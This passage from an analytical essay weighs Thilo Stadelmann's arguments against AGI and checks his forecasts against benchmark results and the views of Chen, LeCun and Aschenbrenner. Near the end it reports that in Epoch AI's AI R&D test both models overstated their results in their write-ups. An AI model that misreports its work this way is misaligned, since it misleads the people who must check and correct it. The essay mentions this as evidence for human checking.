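where f(M, t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the share of task t in the mix. (This is their formula written out for a finite list of tasks.) Take an invented model that scores 0.95 on office tasks and 0.20 on tasks that require learning on the job over months. If the second kind makes up a tenth of the mix, the model scores 0.875, and if it makes up half, 0.575. Much of the quarrel over whether AGI has arrived is a quarrel over Q. Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide whether a model fails on the hardest tasks or on trivial ones. Stadelmann's best reply to Chen and colleagues starts here. A person who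 solves research problems in mathematics can be trusted with easy questions, and a language model's hardest success is a much poorer guide to its easiest failure.

### World models and "machine common sense"

The fourth premise, from his April 2025 talk, conflicts with his January 2025 essay, in which he considers it conceivable that neuroscience will lead to world models that handle cause and effect better. Stadelmann calls this a kind of "machine common sense" and thinks the same insights could cut the data and electricity the models need by orders of magnitude, though the result would still not be AGI. His ZHAW staff profile, *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*, lists world models and biology-inspired neural systems among his research interests.

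The two statements may be compatible, since in the essay he calls the new techniques "ML methods" and so perhaps counts them as the same principle, machine learning. But then machine learning can get beyond the purely statistical view that he treats as its fundamental limit. If he counts them as a new principle, there is one on the horizon after all. Either way, he does not explain why a system that has common sense, grasps causes and needs only modest amounts of data would still fall short of AGI. He also writes that it is reasonable to look ahead in AI by five years at most, which would limit "will not become AGI" to something like "not before 2030".

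In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the AI textbook that Stadelmann calls definitive, says the field has used world models since the 1950s. Deep Blue's world model was the rules of chess. The newer problem is how a machine can learn such a model for an environment whose rules nobody can write down.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a similar diagnosis but reaches a different conclusion. He rejects language models as the route to general intelligence but thinks another route exists. In a 2022 position paper, he argued that predicting tokens can't give a system the structured representations it needs to plan. He proposed a network that turns an observation into a compact internal description and predicts how an action will change that description. A planner can then simulate several actions before choosing one.

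Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, answers that language models already are world models of a restricted kind. A world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state. For a language model, the state s is the text so far, the only kind of action a is to add a token, and T(s, a) is s with that token at the end. Dubois's claim is correct but proves little, since a crude table of word frequencies would fit the same definition. The model learns only which token to choose, and the transition is trivial.

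Dubois has better evidence in OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could still read the whole board position from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. Token prediction can therefore produce a model of what the tokens describe. Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so the result doesn't show how well a language model represents a kitchen or a company.

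Language models also learn about causes secondhand, from texts that describe actions and their results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats predicting an action and predicting its result as the same kind of problem, but adds that explicit training on records of interaction makes a model better at predicting results.

Such records are scarce. Dubois estimates that there are roughly 10⁹ samples, compared with 10¹³ tokens of internet text, and agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot do the kind of planning he wants. This shortage is a better argument for scepticism than the general nature of statistics, but more robots and simulators could remove it.

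### TESCREAL and Aschenbrenner

Stadelmann argues that the technology gives little reason to expect AGI, and that many people in the industry expect it because of their worldview. He draws on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In his account, these philosophies share a story in which humans are information processors on decaying hardware, machines will soon equal and then surpass them, and people should therefore become more like machines.

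In the essay he traces this belief to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that could work out everything from complete data and perfect models. He says neither condition can be met. That is true, but humans don't meet them either and still have general intelligence.

Stadelmann describes a community that influences policy "on a belief basis (no scientific or technical arguments involved!)". His main example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. The description is wrong about Aschenbrenner, whose case for AGI is an extrapolation from trends, although the series does have a strong ideological and geopolitical slant. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used for training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add about as much again. Combined, this is a factor of 10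 a year, or 10,000 over four years. He adds gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. Growth of this kind had taken models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He therefore expected another jump of that size by 2027 and thought AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

The last step is the weak one. Computing power is measurable, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are loose comparisons, and multiplying computing power by the same amount again may not produce the same improvement. Stadelmann's third premise is an objection to this step, and he would have done better to press that objection than to deny that there was an argument. In a March 2025 survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 76% of AI researchers also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

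The worldview explanation also doesn't fit Chen and his colleagues, who argue from test results and from what people accept as evidence of intelligence in one another. Their case doesn't depend on a transhuman future. Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. At most, readers have reason to check more carefully when an author clearly wants the conclusion to be right.

That also applies to Stadelmann, who has been open about it. Livenet's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a December 2023 report on a Swiss Christian news site, quotes him as saying that the dispute over AI's future is about worldview, not science. He also says that believers have as much right to spread hope as others have to predict doom.

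### Human worth and extended intelligence

Stadelmann gave the basis for his own hope in slides he showed in October 2024 at the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for science and religion. On how to strengthen human worth, he writes that humans are "created in the image of God, having an indwelling spirit". He describes being human in terms of relationships, responsibility and the acceptance of limits. On another slide, he writes that AI is a tool and not a personal counterpart, explaining that "it just isn't".

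He makes this point for a general audience in the TEDx talk, where he invites listeners to say "I am wonderfully made" together with the "parents" of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration speaks of dignity, but the phrase comes from Psalm 139.

Because of this view of people, he recommends renaming AI "extended intelligence", as he and Segessenmann had proposed in their 2023 article. In the essay, he compares AI to a pair of glasses, which extend what a person can do but are useless unless someone wears them. The new name is sensible as advice about responsibility, because whoever sets a system to work should answer for the result, but it describes a chatbot better than an agent that works for days on its own. Chen and colleagues agree that today's models act only when a person gives them a task, but they don't think intelligence requires having one's own goals.

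Stadelmann also warns that people may surrender to machines because they credit them with a competence they don't have. He opens the talk with Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue. In the first game, a bug made Deep Blue play a random move, which Kasparov took for a sign of superior intelligence. Stadelmann says Kasparov lost the match to his own fear. Kasparov won that first game, but he resigned the second in a position he could probably have drawn and lost the match in the sixth. Fear may well have hurt him, but he was also playing a machine that examined some 200 million positions a second.

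His engineering claims are that language models make errors in individual cases, learn shortcuts, and don't keep learning after release. Experiments can test these claims, and developers can change these properties. His claims that humans differ from machines in kind, and that human worth doesn't depend on skills, are matters of worldview that no benchmark can test. The problem is that he also uses the worldview claims to support a prediction. He says in the talk that AI can't "automate the whole you", which is true of a person, but an employer who replaces a translator only needs the translations.

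Stadelmann has a good reply to anyone who thinks his faith requires AGI to be impossible. If human worth doesn't depend on ability, a machine with every human ability would not reduce it. Those who expect AGI can reply just as well that they need not think little of human beings. A Christian who shares Stadelmann's view of human dignity could find Aschenbrenner's trend lines convincing, and a transhumanist could agree with LeCun that language models will never reach AGI.

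## How his assessment has changed since 2022, and how his forecasts have fared

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Stadelmann has made several predictions about AI that specify a date, and two of those dates have passed. In 2023 he described AI as a useful tool with no concept of truth and said that machines would never be capable of all that intelligence involves. He still holds that view, but he now expects AI to do much more on its own and has changed his mind about how people should supervise it.

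### Before ChatGPT

There is little evidence of Stadelmann's views from before ChatGPT. Technik und Wissen's *Müssen proaktiv neue Technologien miteinbeziehen* is an interview with him and the head of BW-TEC, a family firm that was working on an AI project with ZHAW. It dates from Stadelmann's time as scientific director of the ZHAW digital initiative, between January 2019 and March 2021. They discuss how AI can help small firms introduce new products or processes, which is still a theme of his talks.

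ZHAW lists a 2022 preprint, *A theory of natural intelligence*, which Stadelmann wrote with the neuroscientists Christoph von der Malsburg and Benjamin Grewe. He was therefore looking to biology for other principles of intelligence before he became a regular media guest on language models, so his scepticism about current methods is probably not just a reaction to ChatGPT.

### The first months of ChatGPT

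On 2 April 2023, Stadelmann gave a talk in Meilen, Switzerland, about where generative AI was heading. His slides, *ChatGPT etc* (Stadelmann, 2023), presented the new systems as personal assistants that suggest ideas, draft texts and summarise, provided that users can check the result. He wrote that the tool makes users who can do so about five times faster but is dangerous for laypeople because it invents things. He credits the slides to his colleague Mark Cieliebak, so some of the wording may be Cieliebak's.

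A sample conversation in the slides happens to illustrate the danger. ChatGPT first names Neil Armstrong as commander of Apollo 11, but a few questions later it says the commander was Michael Collins, who was the command module pilot. Someone who doesn't already know the mission may not notice the error.

Stadelmann gives no source for the factor of five, and it can apply only to work that the tool helps with. If the tool helps with half of someone's job, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of the previous time, so the person is about 1.7 times as fast.

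The Meilen slides also contain his first dated forecast, that the technology would be greatly refined over the next two years "ohne sich grundlegend zu ändern" (without changing fundamentally).

Swiss media sought him out that year. An older ZHAW profile lists pieces in 20 Minuten, NZZ am Sonntag and Finanzen und Wirtschaft, and the current one adds the television news programme 10 vor 10. An article by his speaker agency, *AI expert Prof. Dr. Thilo Stadelmann and the hype surrounding Artificial Intelligence* (Schlangenotto, 2023), quotes from two other interviews, with the television magazine Fenster zum Sonntag and the financial adviser Swiss Life Select. He called ChatGPT "a kind of sparring partner for quite a few tasks" and said developers would not get rid of all its errors with current technology.

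In the same article, he said that if developers always take humans as the reference point, AI "will be absolutely safe and can become arbitrarily intelligent", which sounds unlike him. By 2025 he was telling audiences that the future of AI was not general intelligence. He may have changed his mind, but Schlangenotto also quotes him as saying that intelligence involves "much more than machines will ever be able to do", so he apparently held both views at once. They are compatible if "arbitrarily intelligent" meant arbitrarily good at serving people. The promise of absolute safety is harder to reconcile with what he wrote later.

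### A revolution in technology or in usefulness

In 2023 Stadelmann, Grewe and the entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann published an article in Finanzen und Wirtschaft headlined "ChatGPT läutet Tech-Revolution ein" (ChatGPT heralds a tech revolution). In the 2025 essay, Stadelmann appears to retract that claim, writing that people are talking about AI "not because of a technological revolution" but because of a "utility revolution".

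They almost certainly are not. He twice cites the 2023 article itself as his source for the "utility revolution". The older ZHAW profile gives a longer version of the headline, which begins "Suddenly useful". In Meilen, Stadelmann had already said that generative AI had passed the "Nützlichkeits-Singularität" (singularity of usefulness). The German version of the essay (Stadelmann, 2025), which existed by December 2024, uses the matching term "Nützlichkeits-Revolution". Only the headline is inconsistent with this, and newspapers usually write their own headlines.

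Stadelmann writes in the essay that if there was a technological revolution, it would by then be seven years old. He means the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that language models still use. He apparently counts anything less than a new design of that kind as refinement.

### From drafting text to operating a computer

Stadelmann has used the phrase "personal assistant" throughout his talks since 2023, but its meaning has changed. In Meilen he described an assistant that wrote drafts for a person to use. In his slides for the Faraday Institute in October 2024, he wrote of "AI agents as personal assistants", adding "no superintelligence" in brackets. The essay explains that he expected language models to become such agents by prompting themselves for a while before returning to the user. In his April 2025 talk, *How not to fear AI*, he expected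 assistants "able for example to operate our computer to do our bidding".

Such an agent works in a loop. The model receives a picture of the screen or the code behind a web page, chooses an action such as a click or typed text, receives the new state of the screen, and chooses again. The talk cites *AI agents for computer use*, a 2025 review of such systems that Stadelmann co-wrote with his doctoral student Pascal Sager and others. ZHAW lists a journal version from 2026.

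By July 2026 he was offering a talk on the subject. His summary on the website of his agency, Premium Speakers, says that AI systems "recently became 'agentic'" and now work on longer tasks "with certain autonomy", reading and writing files, browsing the web and using other software. He asks whether this is a breakthrough in productivity or "the conduit for a jobocalypse", but doesn't answer in the summary. He probably asks the question to promote the talk, since another summary on the same page lists massive job displacement among the "doomsday scenarios" he rejects.

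Stadelmann has also stopped using one of his explanations. In Berlin in April 2023, he attributed the models' weakness in logic to the "Sofortantwort", the instant answer. That explanation is missing from both the essay and the 2025 talk, in which the model "computes for 10 seconds" before failing the surgeon riddle. He now bases his case on truth and causation. As far as these texts show, he never said that the earlier explanation no longer applied, and he still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks.

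### World models and other principles

His ZHAW research profile has also changed. In July 2024 it listed "robust and practical deep learning", "learning to learn" and, surprisingly for a critic of AGI, "more general AI". Two years later it listed world models, biology-inspired neural systems and "pro-human AI design", which means building AI that strengthens human abilities instead of eroding them. The German page, ZHAW's *Prof. Dr. Thilo Stadelmann*, still had the old list in May 2026, so the profile doesn't show when his focus shifted. His publications suggest that the shift was gradual, from the 2022 preprint to a 2025 conference paper on world models for controlling industrial processes. He hasn't given up on generality, since the new profile still mentions "increasingly general real-world AI systems".

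This research bears on his claim that the field has no alternative to current machine learning. He was more open to alternatives in his January 2025 essay than in his TEDx talk three months later. The 2026 journal article, where Stadelmann and colleagues call other forms of machine learning "conceivable, but not yet mature", is closer to the essay. The most likely reason the talk differs is that he simplified for the stage. In the article, they also make a more careful claim about AGI, that nobody knows a path to it. This is easier to defend than a prediction that it will not come.

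The journal received the article in October 2025 and accepted it on 9 February 2026, so it cannot show what he thinks of the mathematical proofs and the stronger agents of the following autumn. ZHAW announced an introduction to AI by him for new students on 10 September 2026, but the programme lists only the questions he would answer.

### Why checking is no longer enough

In 2023 Stadelmann's advice for dealing with errors was to use the tool for things you can check. He and his colleagues still want a competent person to verify results, but they no longer think this is enough. According to psychological research they cite, people whose only job is to supervise a machine get bored and start approving its output mechanically.

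Their remedy is "co-learning", in which the person and the system learn from each other over a long period. The person's corrections become training data, and the system gives explanations that help the person see where it is reliable. One of their examples is a military rescue team that must decide under time pressure whether a wounded man is the missing soldier. The team would first practise with its AI system in a training centre full of cameras and sensors. Engineers would later use the recordings to retrain the model, while the team leader would learn when the system tends to be overconfident.

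Today's language models do not keep learning after release, so without the later retraining only the human in the pair would learn. Much of the proposal is speculative, as its authors say, but it responds to a real problem with the 2023 advice. That advice suits a chatbot that returns a paragraph, whereas checking several hours of an agent's work may take almost as much skill and patience as doing it.

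### The forecasts

Most of his forecasts are cautious, and some are hard to get wrong. For example, a single mistake by any chatbot is enough to confirm his forecast that developers would not remove all errors.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | The technology will be greatly refined without changing fundamentally | April 2025 | Refinement correct; "no fundamental change" doubtful because of reasoning models |
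| July 2023 | Current technology will not get rid of all errors | None | Correct so far |
| October 2024 | Great refinement, but "no fundamental leaps in technology" | October 2026 | Correct about the basic method, a poor guide to abilities |
| January 2025 | Progress is unlikely to be slower than before | "Coming years" | Correct so far; it has sped up |
| January 2025 | AI will be as useful as a capable personal assistant, without AGI | About five years | Assistants largely achieved; "without AGI" depends on the definition |
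| April 2025 | Fundamental limitations will remain in "GPT 5, 6, 7" | GPT-7 | Elementary errors remain but are rarer |

The October 2024 slides also contain the line "Autonomy breakthrough in 2025?" about robots. As a question, it doesn't count as a forecast.

### Were reasoning models a fundamental leap?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, well within the two years of the Meilen forecast and about a month before Stadelmann made his second forecast in the Faraday talk. The answer to this question therefore matters most for the Meilen forecast.

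There is a good case that the move to reasoning models was not a leap. A reasoning model is still a transformer that computes probabilities for the next token, so by the standard of 2017 nothing fundamental changed. Researchers had already reported in 2022 that language models do better on many problems when they write out the steps, and developers had already used training by reward to make ChatGPT helpful. Most people would call combining and scaling up known techniques refinement.

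The opposing argument can start from the Berlin slides, where Stadelmann attributed a fundamental limit to the way models worked, by answering instantly. Reasoning models work differently, and if the limit was fundamental because of how the models worked, then changing how they work is a fundamental change. It also gave developers, who previously had to rely mainly on training a better model, the option of improving results by letting the same model compute for longer on a hard problem.

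Both cases are sound, because "technology" can mean the design of the network or the way the whole system arrives at an answer. An engineer may reasonably care about the design. But the Meilen audience had come to a talk whose title was about where the journey is heading, and would have taken "without changing fundamentally" as guidance on what to prepare for. As guidance, the forecast was misleading, although it was broadly right that the technology would be "greatly refined".

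### How capable the assistants have become

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR's tasks are largely about software. It now finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months; its March 2025 estimate was about seven months.

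These numbers clearly support the essay's claim that progress has not slowed. They also support Stadelmann's advice to try the tools again periodically, because what is not good enough today "might look different in a quarter". At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by nearly 80% in three months.

Half the time is a low standard for an assistant, however. Suppose that a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. With a horizon of 27 hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

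P(t) = 0.5^(t/27).

The model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, but the calculation puts Stadelmann's point about individual cases in measurable terms by showing how a model can complete work that takes a person several days and still need checking on a short task.

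The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

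It seems fair to count that forecast as largely fulfilled, about three years before the end of the period he allowed. Failing on almost six projects in ten would be unacceptable for a freelancer, but these projects are much harder than most of what people ask of a personal assistant. He also named the right mechanism, language models that prompt themselves over many steps, and his main error was to underestimate how fast this would happen.

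The same results cast doubt on two of his other claims. According to Stadelmann and colleagues, AI models do well at the tasks they were built and tested for, and badly at nearly everything else. A general-purpose model that completes two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects does not fit this description. In the essay, Stadelmann also reassures readers that AI automates individual tasks and not jobs. His example is radiology. People once predicted the profession's decline, but radiologists are now scarce in some places, because reading images is only a small part of their work. A freelance project lies somewhere between a task and a job, so the distinction offers little reassurance to people who make their living by selling such projects one at a time.

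His assessment holds up better against a test of whether AI can improve its own methods. If models could invent new ways of training models, they might quickly find the principles he says are missing. The research group Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to develop a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which supports his rule that someone competent should check.

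Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one. The comparison is also demanding, because Epoch AI measured the models against a single human idea that had worked, and most ideas that researchers try fail.
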